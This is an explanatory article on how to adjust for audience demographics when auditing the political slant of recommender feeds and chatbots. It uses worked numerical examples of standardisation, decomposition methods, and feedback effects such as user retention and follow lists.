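# Adjusting for audience demographics when auditing the political slant of recommendation systems and chatbots

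## What a political slant audit measures and how the audience affects it

A political slant audit is a study of whether a feed, search engine, advertising system or chatbot gives people content that favours one side of politics. Researchers collect what the system shows, score it on a scale from left to right and average the scores. Because these systems select content partly based on who is using them, a slant in the average can come from the system, its users or both. Demographic standardisation is meant to separate the two by calculating what each system's slant would be if every system served the same mix of people.

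Suppose two video feeds are scored on a scale from −1 (wholly left-leaning) to +1 (wholly right-leaning). The first averages −0.1 and the second +0.1, and a newspaper reports that the second leans right. The whole gap comes from the ages of the feeds' audiences. On both feeds, users under 50 receive content averaging −0.2, and users 50 or over receive content averaging +0.2. Three quarters of the first feed's users are under 50, while three quarters of the second feed's users are 50 or over.

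That does not necessarily mean the second feed is free of slant. Its older users may receive right-leaning videos because they like them, or because the system predicts from their age that they will. Younger people may have left because of what it showed them. Both feeds might also show everyone videos further to the right than they would see in date order, which comparing the two feeds could not reveal.

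### What auditors score

*Problematic Machine Behavior* (Bandy, 2021), a review of 62 algorithm audits, defines such an audit as "an empirical study investigating a public algorithmic system for potential problematic behavior". Auditors can read the system's code, query it directly with software, write programs that impersonate users, or hire real people to do the testing. Bandy treats impersonation that affects real users as a separate method. He left out nine papers on how people experience an algorithm, because they studied human rather than machine behaviour. That distinction is hard to maintain for a personalised feed, because the user's past clicks are among the system's inputs.

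Slant is how far a piece of content, or the average of many pieces, favours one political side on a stated scale. Auditors can have people or a language model judge each article, video or answer. They can also give each newspaper or channel one score and apply it to everything that outlet publishes. Scoring outlets takes less work, but it counts a conservative station's weather forecast as conservative.

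Some audits infer an item's political slant from where people share it. Brookings' *Echo chambers, rabbit holes, and ideological bias* describes a study in which researchers collected the YouTube links that people had posted in 1,230 political communities on the discussion site Reddit. They assumed that a video shared in a conservative community is, on average, conservative. They then trained a language model on titles, tags and descriptions to score the many videos nobody had posted there. In the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), two language models from different companies rated each ChatGPT answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side).

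An audit of a personalised feed or a chatbot scores an average over people, occasions and items. Unlike a newspaper's front page, which is the same for every reader, a feed differs between users, and a chatbot can word its answer differently each time the same person asks. The auditor therefore has to choose how to weight what is averaged. Averaging over every item shown lets a few heavy users dominate the result, while averaging over users gives someone who opens the app once a month as much influence as someone who uses it all day.

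Many chatbot audits avoid the difficulty by sending questions through a programming interface, with no real user involved. The Algorithms+Elections Project researchers object that this method misses the memory and built-in instructions of the product people actually use.

### Four questions inside "model bias"

People who argue about whether a system is biased are often asking different questions, and the correct answer to one can be wrong for another.

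The served slant is the average slant of what a system actually showed the people who used it. A regulator worried about an election wants this number, because any effect the content had was on the people who saw it. The served slant should reflect audience composition, meaning the mix of people a system serves, so −0.1 and +0.1 are the correct values for the two imaginary feeds.

Standardisation is meant to estimate what a target population would receive. The target population is whatever group the auditor wants to draw conclusions about, such as all adults in a country. A government department choosing a chatbot for its staff needs to know what those staff would get, regardless of who uses the product elsewhere. If half the target population is under 50, both imaginary feeds have a standardised slant of zero.

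To measure how much slant a system adds, an auditor needs a comparator, such as a chronological feed, a rival product, or the same chatbot with its memory off. The system effect is the difference in slant between the system and its comparator for the same people. Developers want this measure because the ranking rule is the part they can change, and users may want it when deciding whether to switch personalisation off. Researchers have compared the algorithmic and chronological feeds on X in this way.

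An audit's result depends heavily on what the recommendations are compared with. In the YouTube study, recommendations drifted moderately to the right for everyone, including liberals, as participants clicked from video to video. The Brookings account of the study gives two possible explanations. The algorithm may favor conservative videos from a balanced library, or it may accurately reflect a library that leans conservative. The researchers could not tell from their data which was correct. Comparing the recommendations with a random draw from the library would show a system effect in the first case but not in the second.

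Parties and candidates care about whether a system treats left and right users symmetrically, as does any user who suspects that the other side gets a better deal. Democracy Reporting International's *Political Exposure Bias in Recommender Systems*, a review of election audits, describes 323 experiments on TikTok before the 2024 US election. Republican-aligned accounts received 11.8 per cent more party-consistent recommendations than Democratic-aligned accounts, which saw about 7.5 per cent more content from the other party. An average over all the accounts could show a tilt to the right, but not that the two kinds of account were treated differently.

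The answers can easily differ. One system might move everybody's content 0.2 to the right of the comparator, while another moves left-wing users' content 0.2 to the left and right-wing users' content 0.2 to the right. With an evenly split audience, the second, polarising system has an average effect of zero and passes a test of symmetry, even though it changes the political slant of what every user sees. The YouTube researchers distinguished the two patterns as "system-wide ideological bias" and "echo chamber". They found both, but the system-wide drift to the right was much larger. The ChatGPT audit found a small polarising shift, with answers moving towards the user's own party when memory was on. A shift towards the views a chatbot attributes to the person asking is called accommodation.

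### Confounders, mediators and selection

Serious illness both sends people to hospital and kills them, so people in hospital would die more often than people at home even if hospital care did them no harm. Illness is therefore a confounder when comparing the two death rates. In a slant audit, a confounder is a characteristic that influences both which system people use and the political content they receive. Age is the confounder in the puzzle of the two feeds.

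Audits that rely on people's watch histories can also mix up the effects of recommendations and users' own choices. If a user's history fills up with right-wing videos, YouTube may have recommended more and more of them, or the user may have kept choosing them from varied recommendations. The Brookings researchers removed this choice. In autumn 2020 they recruited 527 people with real YouTube accounts, randomly assigned each a starting video, and told each to click the recommendation in the same position every time, for 20 steps. The recommendations still reflected each person's past activity on the site, but new choices could no longer affect them.

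A mediator is a variable that the system changes and that in turn affects slant. Suppose drinking coffee late makes a student sleep three hours less, and the lost sleep lowers their mark in the next day's exam. Comparing only students who slept equally long would make the coffee look harmless, because it lowers marks by reducing sleep. On a social network, the list of accounts a user follows can be a mediator. The platform suggests accounts, the user follows some of them, and their posts fill the feed. An auditor who adjusts for the follow list may remove part of the effect under study.

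Selection is a problem when the people in the data differ from those missing from it. A restaurant that surveys its diners will find them fairly content, since people who hated the food have stopped coming. Feeds lose users in the same way, and those who remain may be the ones the slant suits. The audit itself can also cause selection, because people willing to install a researcher's browser extension may differ from people who refuse.

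Standardisation adjusts for the confounders that the auditor has measured. The auditor sorts users into strata, which are groups that share the same values of the adjusted characteristics, such as women aged 18 to 29. The auditor then finds the average slant within each stratum and averages those figures, weighting each stratum by its share of the target population. The weights are the same for every system compared, so two feeds with different audiences are scored as if their audiences had the same mix of these groups.

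An auditor who mistakenly adjusts for a mediator can't detect the error from the result, because the arithmetic works equally well. Age is fairly safe to adjust for because no feed can change it. Party is harder because it may influence which platform people choose, and years on the platform may then change it.

### Whether congenial content is bias or service

Suppose an audit finds that a feed gives conservatives mostly conservative content and progressives mostly progressive content. Some people would call that a fault, and others would say the feed is working as it should.

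The second group holds that people reveal what they want by what they follow, click and linger on, and that a feed that ignored this would serve them worse. In their view, a newsagent does not wrong a reader who chooses to buy a conservative newspaper. Brookings researchers, summarising their own and earlier work on YouTube, conclude that users choose harmful or polarising content when it is available, and that the platform does not consistently push it at them.

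US policy is compatible with this view. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), a White House memorandum on buying AI, forbids developers to intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's outputs unless those judgments are "prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end ...". The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, has proposed a similar test. It would pursue companies that distort outputs towards undisclosed objectives instead of those users request or reasonably expect, according to a summary by the law firm Arnold & Porter, *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026). Partisan users who expect partisan content would seem to have little basis for complaint under either text.

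One opposing argument is that feeds play a part in elections, where a level playing field and varied information matter to people other than the user. Democracy Reporting International raises this in response to the argument that platforms are private companies, free to promote what they like as long as their lean is visible. Feeds also differ from newsagents, whose customers can see the other papers on the rack. The YouTube researchers add that personalisation that is harmless in sport or music may, in news and health, confine people to anti-vaccine or extremist circles.

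The service argument is strongest when a person has asked for the lean, and it weakens as the system guesses more of what the person wants. A 70-year-old who has never clicked on politics, and who gets right-leaning videos because other 70-year-olds watch them, has expressed no political preference for the system to serve. The argument also doesn't cover what Democracy Reporting International calls "default bias". In several audits around the 2024 US and 2025 German elections, accounts that followed nobody, or engaged equally with all sides, still received more right-leaning content. The pattern was strong on X, visible on TikTok and weak on Instagram. Chatbots are a harder case. Someone who asks how tariffs have affected the country has asked for information, and if the chatbot's memory of old conversations changes the emphasis of its answer, it is debatable whether the user "prompted" that.

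How to read a standardised result depends on whether congenial content counts as a service or as bias. Suppose the target population is evenly divided between two parties and a feed slants content towards each user's own party by the same amount. Standardising by party then gives an average slant of zero. That average is enough for an auditor who regards congenial content as a service, but misleading for one who regards it as bias, because complete segregation would also produce zero. The second auditor should look at the gap between the party groups, which can be calculated from the same strata.

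### The public dispute

Governments have begun to write rules on the subject without agreeing on what to measure. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess and reduce risks to civic discourse and to offer a feed that does not rely on profiling, but Democracy Reporting International finds no explicit duty of political balance in it. In January 2026, the European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) announced a wider inquiry into how X manages the risks of its recommender systems. The inquiry now covers X's switch to a recommender built on its chatbot Grok, according to Advanced Television's *EC probes Grok, X*. The announcement does not mention political slant, though The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok* links the move to concerns about algorithmic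 bias.

In the United States the pressure falls on chatbots. The FTC (2026) asked for public comment on treating undisclosed ideological steering of AI as possible deception. Noble and Tsukayama (2026), writing for a digital rights group in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, replied that the government may not make itself the arbiter of truth. Federal buyers are moving in somewhat different directions. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, reports that on 20 October 2026 the Pentagon issued contract templates for enforcing the White House's neutrality principles. The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, had just dropped most of that wording from its own standard clause. It kept a right to test models for bias and "unsolicited ideological content", according to Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition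 policy for new contracts*. Vought suggests tests with pairs of prompts on political topics as one kind of evidence that agencies may request from vendors, but does not specify whose questions the prompts should resemble or what mix of users the results should represent.

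## How standardisation works and what it assumes

The mix of users that an audit should represent enters the calculation as a set of weights. Write aᵢ for the share of feed A's users in stratum i, and xᵢ for the mean slant of what those users received. Then

served slant of A = Σ aᵢxᵢ

where Σ means "add up over all the strata". To standardise, the auditor keeps the slants and replaces the feed's own shares with tᵢ, the shares of the target population:

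standardised slant of A = Σ tᵢxᵢ

Both formulas count each user once. An auditor who cares more about heavy users can replace shares of people with shares of viewing time.

Standardisation comes from mortality statistics. According to *Standardization and Control for Confounding in Observational Studies* (Keiding and Clayton, 2014), Chadwick proposed to London's Statistical Society in December 1843 that average age at death could be used to compare the health of districts. The actuary Neison objected a month later that no two districts had the same mix of ages. A district full of young families will have a low average age at death even if it is a healthy place to live. Neison recalculated each district's figure as if its population had the same mix of ages as London's.

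### Splitting the gap between two systems

Suppose 70% of feed A's users and 30% of feed B's users are young, and the rest are old. The slants are as follows.

| | Feed A | Feed B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of users who are young | 70% | 30% |
| Mean slant, young users | −0.20 | −0.15 |
| Mean slant, old users | +0.20 | +0.25 |
| Served slant | −0.08 | +0.13 |
| Standardised slant, half young and half old | 0.00 | +0.05 |

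Feed A's served slant is 0.7 × (−0.20) + 0.3 × 0.20, or −0.08. The same calculation for feed B gives +0.13, so the raw gap is 0.21. If both audiences were half young and half old, the gap would be 0.05. The other 0.16 is there because feed B has more old users.

Evelyn Kitagawa, a demographer at the University of Chicago, published a general formula for this split in 1955. Write bᵢ and yᵢ for feed B's shares and slants. Stratum i then contributes bᵢyᵢ − aᵢxᵢ to the raw gap, which is the same as

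(bᵢ − aᵢ)(xᵢ + yᵢ)/2 + (yᵢ − xᵢ)(aᵢ + bᵢ)/2

Multiplying out the brackets confirms this, because the terms that mix one feed's share with the other feed's slant cancel. Adding up over the strata gives

raw gap = Σ (bᵢ − aᵢ)(xᵢ + yᵢ)/2 + Σ (yᵢ − xᵢ)(aᵢ + bᵢ)/2

The first sum, the composition part, multiplies the difference in each age group's audience share by that group's average slant across the two feeds. In the example, young users contribute (0.3 − 0.7) × (−0.175) = 0.07 and old users contribute (0.7 − 0.3) × 0.225 = 0.09, for a total of 0.16. The second sum, the within-stratum part, is the difference in what similar users receive. Feed B is 0.05 further right for both young and old users, so this part is 0.05 whatever weights the auditor uses.

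The within-stratum part is a remainder that includes everything the strata fail to capture, so it does not isolate the system's own tilt. *Decomposing mental health inequities*, a study of ethnic and gender gaps in the UK, cautions that the corresponding part of its results includes the contribution of unobserved factors.

Economists usually make the split with regressions. In 1973 Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder, working separately on wage gaps, each fitted one regression per group to predict pay from characteristics such as schooling. The Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition attributes the "explained" part of the gap to differences in average characteristics, and the "unexplained" part to differences in the regression coefficients, meaning that the same characteristics go with different pay. An auditor would fit one regression per feed to predict each user's slant from characteristics such as age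 and education.

Oaxaca and Sierminska (2025), in *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa*, proved that the two methods give identical answers when the outcome is yes or no, every characteristic is categorical and the regression is ordinary least squares. The result also holds for slant, which is a score, because a least-squares regression on a full set of stratum indicators returns the mean slant of each stratum. The methods diverge when the regression uses a simpler specification, such as one that assumes slant rises linearly with age.

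Kitagawa's formula needs only group shares and group averages, as Oaxaca and Sierminska point out. A platform could therefore publish those and let outsiders do the calculation without seeing anybody's records. Regression makes it easier to see which characteristics contribute to the composition part. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) therefore uses Kitagawa's formula for the total and a regression to examine occupation, industry, seniority and location.

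### Weighting, raking and matching

Survey researchers call the same calculation post-stratification. They give each respondent a weight equal to their stratum's share of the target population divided by its share of the sample. If half the target population is young, each young user of feed A gets a weight of 0.5/0.7, about 0.71, and each old user gets 0.5/0.3, about 1.67. The weighted average of their slants is 0.00, the same as the standardised figure. Auditors can also use the weights to estimate other statistics, such as the share of users whose content has an average slant above +0.5. Giesecke and Jann, in *Decomposition methods 6. Reweighting*, present a version from economics that uses weights to estimate a whole distribution.

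Post-stratification requires the target share of every combination of characteristics, such as women aged 18 to 29 with a degree, but auditors often know only the separate totals for age, sex and education. Raking adjusts the weights to match the age totals, then the sex totals, then the education totals, and repeats the cycle until all of them fit. It largely preserves how the characteristics combine in the sample. A raked sample can therefore match every total and still contain too many older men without degrees. If a feed sends right-leaning content mainly to those men, the audit will overstate how much of it the whole audience sees.

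Matching pairs each user of feed B with a similar user of feed A, discards unmatched users and compares the two users in each pair. If every feed B user has a match, the result is the gap between the feeds for feed B's mix of users. If many do not, the target population is only the users who were matched, which may not be a group anyone intended to study.

If an auditor knows who uses a system and its overall slant, but not the slant by stratum, indirect standardisation can still produce a figure. The auditor takes the stratum slants from a reference system, calculates what this audience would have received there, and compares that with the served slant. This can mislead when the auditor ranks several systems. Suppose two feeds both give young users −0.20 and old users +0.20, while a reference system gives them −0.10 and +0.10. If 80% of the first feed's users are young, its served slant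 of −0.12 is 0.06 to the left of the expected −0.06. If 20% of the second feed's users are young, its served slant is 0.06 to the right of the expected value. The two feeds score 0.12 apart even though they give each age group the same slant. The statistician Yule, quoted by Keiding and Clayton, judged in 1934 that indirect standardisation was "hardly a method of standardisation at all".

### When the choice of population reverses the answer

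In the first example, the choice of target did not affect the gap. In a second example, feed A again gives young users −0.20 and old users +0.20, while feed B gives them 0.00 and +0.10. Feed B is then further right than feed A for young users but further left for old users.

| Target population | Feed A | Feed B | Further right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% young | −0.12 | +0.02 | B |
| 20% young | +0.12 | +0.08 | A |

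The two feeds tie when a third of the target population is young. Feed A is further right when the share is smaller, and feed B is when it is larger. Both rankings are correct for their target populations, and collecting more data would not produce a single ranking, because the feeds differ in opposite directions for different groups. Kitagawa warned in 1964 that no single summary figure can replace a comparison of the group rates. For an auditor, this means publishing the slant of each stratum next to the standardised total, and choosing the target population before seeing the results.

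The same problem affects the split. If feed A's actual audience is 80% young and feed B's is 20% young, the served slants are −0.12 and +0.08, and the raw gap is 0.20. Measured on feed A's audience, feed B is 0.14 further right, which leaves 0.06 for composition. Measured on feed B's audience, feed B is 0.04 further left, which leaves 0.24 for composition. Kitagawa's formula averages the two results, giving 0.05 for the difference between the feeds and 0.15 for composition. The arithmetic is correct, but the averages hide the disagreement over which feed is further right.

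Under the assumptions discussed below, the figure for feed A's audience estimates how the content that feed A's current users see would change if they moved to feed B. The figure for feed B's audience compares the two feeds for feed B's current users. *Double Machine Learning for Inequality Decompositions* (Flachaire and Picard, 2025) connects the choice of audience to research on treatment effects, where the average effect on people who received a treatment can differ from the average effect it would have had on people who did not.

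In *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?*, Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues (2026) tested how often the choice of reference group changes the sign of a result. They decomposed the difference in death rates between men and women in intensive care, using 139 overlapping subsets of patient records. They analysed each subset with five kinds of model, taking first men and then women as the reference. The table gives the number of subsets in which at least one part of the decomposition changed sign.

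| Model | Subsets with a sign change | Significant at the 5% level |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 27 | 2 |
| Logistic regression | 29 | 2 |
| Neural network | 62 | 17 |
| XGBoost (decision trees) | 62 | 10 |
| TabPFN (pretrained transformer) | 76 | 19 |

In the subset of patients with a moderately high heart rate, the death rate was 3.5 percentage points higher for men. The patients' condition on admission accounted for 2.1 points of that gap with women as the reference, and −0.7 points with men as the reference. The negative figure would mean that the men had arrived in slightly better condition, but it was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

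Many of the sign changes may be noise. The significance test was lenient, since only one of the two estimates had to differ clearly from zero. In addition, 100 of the 139 subsets were random draws from the same patients. The counts are therefore not a reliable estimate of how often sign changes would occur with feeds. But Quintero and colleagues proved that, for linear regression, reversals can occur even with unlimited data, as the two feeds above illustrate. They advise analysts always to report both directions rather than just average them, because a small average can come from two small numbers or from two large ones with opposite signs.

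More elaborate models can introduce other problems. An earlier paper, *Common Functional Decompositions Can Misattribute Differences in Outcomes Between Populations* (Quintero, Stephenson and colleagues, 2025), examined two popular machine-learning techniques for breaking a prediction into contributions from each characteristic. Both could indicate that a characteristic had different effects in two populations when the underlying rule was the same. An auditor using them might conclude that two feeds treat age differently when only the ages of their users differ.

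Some economists pool the two groups instead of choosing between them, an approach David Neumark proposed in 1988. Pooling can understate the gap within strata, as the first example shows. If the two audiences are equal in size, the pooled slant is −0.185 for young users and +0.235 for old ones. Composition then accounts for 0.168 of the raw gap and only 0.042 is left within strata, although feed B is 0.05 further right for everyone. Most of the old users are on feed B, so some of feed B's extra slant enters the average for old users and is counted as an effect of age. The error grows as the audiences overlap less. If they had no strata in common, pooling would attribute the entire gap to composition.

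### What must be true of the users

The arithmetic of standardisation is exact, but it takes further assumptions to interpret the standardised gap as the difference two systems would make to the same people.

The statistics textbook *Causal Inference* (2024) gives an example in which standardisation fully corrects a misleading comparison. Of 20 imaginary patients, 13 receive a heart transplant and 7 of them die, compared with 3 of the 7 who receive none. The transplant therefore appears to raise the risk of death by about a quarter. But the investigators had chosen 75% of the patients in critical condition for a transplant and only 50% of the others. Two thirds of the critical patients die, as do a quarter of the others, whether or not they receive a transplant. Standardised to all 20 patients, the risk of death is 50% either way, so the transplant makes no difference.

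The calculation gives the right answer there because the investigators picked patients at random within each condition. People aren't randomly assigned to TikTok or YouTube, so the auditor has to assume that, within a stratum, the users of feed A and feed B would receive the same slant if they were on the same feed.

The Danish statistician Westergaard showed in 1882 that adjusting for age alone can get a comparison backwards. In the figures that Keiding and Clayton reproduce, 341 Danish doctors died between 1815 and 1870. At the national death rates for men of their age, 301 would have died, so medicine looked like an unhealthy profession. Westergaard then used separate death rates for Copenhagen, the provincial towns and the countryside. The expected number rose to 392 because doctors lived disproportionately in towns, where death rates were higher, and they now looked healthier than their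 neighbours. An auditor who adjusts two feeds only for age and sex could make the same mistake if the young women on one live mostly in cities and those on the other mostly in the country.

Westergaard advised dividing the data until further division no longer changes the result. This is a sensible check, but it can only test recorded characteristics. Standardisation also requires every stratum to contain users of both systems, which soon becomes difficult as the strata multiply. Six age bands, two sexes, four levels of education and 50 US states already make 2,400 strata, and many audits have fewer participants than that.

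If feed A has no users over 75, the data can't show what it would give them. The auditor can leave them out, but then the result no longer describes all adults, or assume that they would get what people in their sixties get. If a stratum is nearly empty, the result depends heavily on a few people. Suppose 4 of 1,000 sampled users are over 75, compared with 10% of the target population. Each of the four then counts as 25 people, and if one of them had content averaging +0.8 instead of 0, the standardised slant of the whole feed would move by 0.02. Flachaire and Picard observe that limited overlap makes weights extreme and unstable, and makes regressions extrapolate to people they have no data on.

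The demographic labels must also be correct. For example, two feeds might both have a slant score of −0.20 for young users and +0.20 for old users, but one audience is 70% young and the other 30%. With correct labels, standardising both feeds to a population that is half young would leave no gap between them. If the age label is wrong for one in five users on each feed, a gap of 0.11 remains, and the feed with more old users looks biased to the right.

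The characteristics used for adjustment must be fixed before people start using the system, since a feed may change its users' interests or the accounts they follow. Keiding and Clayton retell the statistician Simpson's example of a pack of cards that a baby has played with, leaving its favourites, the red cards and the court cards, dirtier than the rest. Colour is unrelated to rank in the whole pack, but the two are associated when the clean and dirty cards are examined separately. Similarly, grouping users by how politically active they have become after a year on a feed could create a false difference between feeds or remove a real one.

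Finally, standardisation assumes that what one user sees does not depend on who else uses the system. It changes each stratum's share of the audience and holds the slant within each stratum fixed. This may be unrealistic for a feed that promotes whatever is getting the most clicks. If feed A went from 70% young to 50% young, the new older users would click on different videos, some of those videos would reach the young, and the young users' slant would no longer be −0.20. This matters if the auditor is predicting what would happen if the whole country joined the feed, but much less to an employer with a few hundred staff, who are too few to change what is popular.

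### Why a single system's score needs a comparator

Standardising one system changes the population that its score describes. In the first example, Feed A's slant went from −0.08 to 0.00. This does not show that the feed is neutral once its young audience is taken into account, because zero is only a point on a scale that somebody designed and does not represent what these people would have seen without the feed's ranking system.

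Feed A's standardised slant of 0.00 is not enough to tell whether its ranking system moves content left or right. Suppose the feed also had a chronological version, which showed the newest posts first. If that version had a slant of −0.30 for young users and +0.10 for old users, its standardised slant would be −0.10, and the ranking system would be moving content 0.10 to the right. If the slants were −0.10 and +0.30 instead, the standardised slant would be +0.10, and the ranking system would be moving content 0.10 to the left.

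The definition of a causal effect explains why. As Keiding and Clayton set it out, a causal effect compares the outcome in a population if its members had been exposed to something with the outcome for the same people if they had not been. A standardised score supplies only one side of that comparison. With a comparator, and the assumptions above, the system effect for the target population is

system effect = Σ tᵢ(yᵢ − xᵢ)

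where yᵢ is now the slant of the system under study and xᵢ that of its comparator.

The comparator can be a rival product. In the first example, feed B is then 0.05 to the right of feed A. This comparison would help someone choosing between the two. It would be less useful to an engineer at feed B, because two products can differ in who posts on them and what their moderators remove, as well as in how they rank posts. It also doesn't show which feed is tilted, since feed B could be adding 0.05 to the right or feed A could be adding 0.05 to the left.

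### Whether to adjust for party

If people report their politics before joining either feed, the feeds can't have influenced their answers, and party is a confounder like age. Leaving it out can create a gap between feeds that treat the same kinds of users the same way. Suppose two feeds both give left-wing users a slant of −0.30 and right-wing users +0.30, and all their users are the same age. On the first feed 60% of users are left-wing, and on the second 40% are. Standardising by age alone leaves slants of −0.06 and +0.06. Standardising by party as well makes them equal.

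An auditor comparing two products should therefore adjust for party if it was measured early enough. In practice, adding three party categories would turn the 2,400 strata above into 7,200. The auditor also has to decide which party shares to use, and this choice affects the score of even a perfectly symmetrical feed. If the target population is 45% left-wing, 35% right-wing and 20% independent, and independents receive content with an average slant of zero, each of these two feeds gets a standardised slant of −0.03. The score is negative because the population has more left-wing than right-wing people, so an auditor who wants a symmetrical feed to score zero would have to give left and right equal weight.

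Adjusting for party also changes the question an audit answers. Jackson and VanderWeele (2017), in *Decomposition analysis to identify intervention targets for reducing disparities*, work through a comparable choice using the wage gap between black and white men in the United States. They estimated that giving both groups the same family circumstances in childhood would remove 26% of the gap. Equalising both childhood circumstances and teenage test scores would remove 74%, and equalising test scores alone would remove 66%. The figures differ because each describes a different intervention.

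An auditor can report the gap adjusted for age alone and then for both age and party. Adjusting for age alone leaves the two feeds above 0.12 apart. Adjusting for party as well removes the gap, so the whole 0.12 comes from people of the same age but different politics having chosen different feeds. The auditor should also report each feed's slant by party, since the slant shown to left and right users differs by 0.60 in both feeds.

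Party is less of a problem when the auditor compares a person's feed with the same person's feed with the ranking system switched off. The person's politics are the same in both, so party cannot distort the average effect, and the auditor needs it only to see whether the ranking system affects left-wing and right-wing users differently. When the auditor compares two products, the date of the survey matters a great deal. If the researchers had asked about politics only after people had spent a few years on the two feeds, the same figures could mean either that the feeds attracted people with different politics or that they changed their users' politics.

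## What goes wrong when the system shapes its own audience

Standardisation treats the audience as independent of the system, but a feed that has run for years has influenced who still uses it, which accounts they follow, what they believe and what other people post for them to read. An auditor who adjusts for these things can remove part of the system's effect, or find an effect where there is none.

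### Who joins and who stays

A new feed starts with 500 left-wing and 500 right-wing users, with equal numbers of each in every age group. It shows users only content from their own side, scored −1 for left-wing users and +1 for right-wing users. The right-wing users like the product better, and after a year 400 of them remain, compared with 200 left-wing users. Each side loses the same share of its users in every age group.

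| | At launch | After a year |
|---|---|---|
| Left-wing users | 500 | 200 |
| Right-wing users | 500 | 400 |
| Served slant | 0.00 | +0.33 |
| Standardised by age | 0.00 | +0.33 |
| Standardised by party, half left and half right | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The served slant after a year is (400 − 200)/600, or +0.33. Standardising by age doesn't change it, because every age group now has two right-wing users for each left-wing one. Standardising by party returns it to zero, which correctly describes what the feed shows each kind of user but hides the feed's loss of 60% of its left-wing users and 20% of its right-wing users.

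The auditor therefore has to report retention by party as a separate result. Retention also needs a baseline, such as a chronological feed, because left-wing users might have left that feed just as fast, for example because a rival platform had opened.

Something like this seems to have happened to Twitter, now X. *Platform Sorting Drives Ideological Fragmentation in the Social Media Ecosystem* (Di Martino, Galeazzi and colleagues, 2026) compared the news links that people shared on six platforms around the 2020 and 2024 US elections. On Twitter, left and centre-left outlets fell from 64% to 44% of links. On a similarity score where 1 means identical, the news sources that drew engagement on Twitter in 2020 scored 0.61 against those on Bluesky in 2024, but only 0.48 against those on Twitter in 2024.

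Among 6,786 users who posted regularly in both periods, 96% of the left-leaning users and 87% of the right-leaning ones stayed on the same side. This fits people moving between platforms better than people changing their minds, though the data do not show why they moved. Some of the change may also be an artefact, because the two Twitter samples came from different collections.

An audience can also be lopsided when neither side leaves faster than the other. Parler was a social network popular with the American right. *Dynamics of Ideological Biases of Social Media Users* (2023) reports that 19.4% of its users dropped out between September and December, compared with 49.7% on Twitter, and that on each platform left and right dropped out at similar rates. Parler leaned right because few people with other views joined, so an auditor comparing retention by party would have seen almost no sign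 of the skew.

Partisans do not always leave at different rates. *Brexit Means Brexit* (Rizoiu, Khuu and colleagues, 2026) followed a Reddit forum on Brexit through 27 periods between 2015 and 2021. More than 70% of users posted in only one period. Users' activity levels predicted whether they came back, but their side on Brexit did not. The data exclude people who read without posting.

An imbalance can reinforce itself. *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* (Zhang, Tekin and colleagues, 2019) models each group's size in the next period as its current size times its retention rate, plus newcomers. If the imaginary feed gains 100 newcomers a year on each side and keeps 80% of its right-wing users and 40% of its left-wing ones, it settles at 500 right-wing and 167 left-wing users, with a served slant of +0.50.

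Those retention rates are constant, but a system that retrains on whoever remains may come to serve the majority better and the minority worse, which pushes the rates further apart. Zhang and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, once a group's share starts to fall, it keeps falling, and the group can disappear. They had systems such as speech recognition and loan approval in mind, but a feed that learns from clicks could meet the same conditions.

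### Whom users follow

Suppose a platform randomly assigns half of its new users a ranked feed and the other half a chronological one, and an auditor examines both groups a year later.

| | Chronological feed | Ranked feed |
|---|---|---|
| Share following mostly right-wing accounts | 20% | 40% |
| Slant for users with a mixed follow list | 0.00 | +0.05 |
| Slant for users with a mostly right-wing list | +0.50 | +0.55 |
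| Served slant | +0.10 | +0.25 |

The ranked feed is 0.15 further right, which is the total effect of having one feed instead of the other. An auditor who adjusts for current follows compares people with the same kind of follow list, finds a gap of 0.05 for both kinds, and reports +0.05. This is the direct effect, which does not pass through the follow list. The other +0.10 is the indirect effect, which arises because the ranked feed led twice as many people to follow mostly right-wing accounts.

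An auditor can miss the indirect effect even without any statistical adjustment. Comparing one person's ranked and chronological feeds on the same afternoon also gives +0.05, because both feeds draw on a follow list that the ranked feed helped to build. The smaller figure is right for estimating what would change immediately if a user switched ranking off, but a regulator asking how the ranking system has changed people's feeds needs the larger one.

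The indirect effects of recommendations can continue after the recommendations stop. In *Delayed and Indirect Impacts of Link Recommendations*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2023) simulated a growing social network with two groups, in which newcomers befriended some friends of friends. A recommended friendship could therefore lead to others that nobody had recommended, and these kept forming after the recommendations ended. When the researchers removed these indirect friendships from the simulation, the network returned faster to the state it would have reached without recommendations.

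Comparing a network before and after a change can mislead, because the network would have changed anyway. In the same simulation, this comparison gave roughly twice the true effect of one recommender on how tightly people clustered, and for another, it gave the effect the wrong sign.

Evidence from real platforms suggests that recommendations affect whom users follow. In *Echo Chambers in the Age of Algorithms* (2024), an audit of Twitter's friend recommender, accounts that followed the recommender's suggestions ended up in denser and more reciprocal networks than accounts that chose whom to follow through social endorsement. These results describe the networks' structure, not their political slant, but later experiments on X have measured changes in whom users follow.

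### What users come to believe

Now suppose nobody leaves the first feed, but 100 of the 500 left-wing users become right-wing because of what they read there. The feed still shows everyone their own side, so the served slant rises from 0 to +0.20. Standardising by users' current party, with equal weights, gives zero, as it did when users left.

Standardising by party at the time of joining gives a different result. Of the users who joined as left-wing, 400 get −1 and 100 get +1, for an average of −0.60. Those who joined as right-wing get +1, so the average of the two groups is +0.20. With an early survey, auditors can therefore detect an effect on beliefs. The survey would not have helped in the retention example, where users left but nobody changed party.

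It is much less certain how much feeds change beliefs in practice, and most of the formal work relies on models. *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System* (2025) describes an earlier model in which recommendations made one user's opinions more extreme, this increased engagement, and the cycle sped up.

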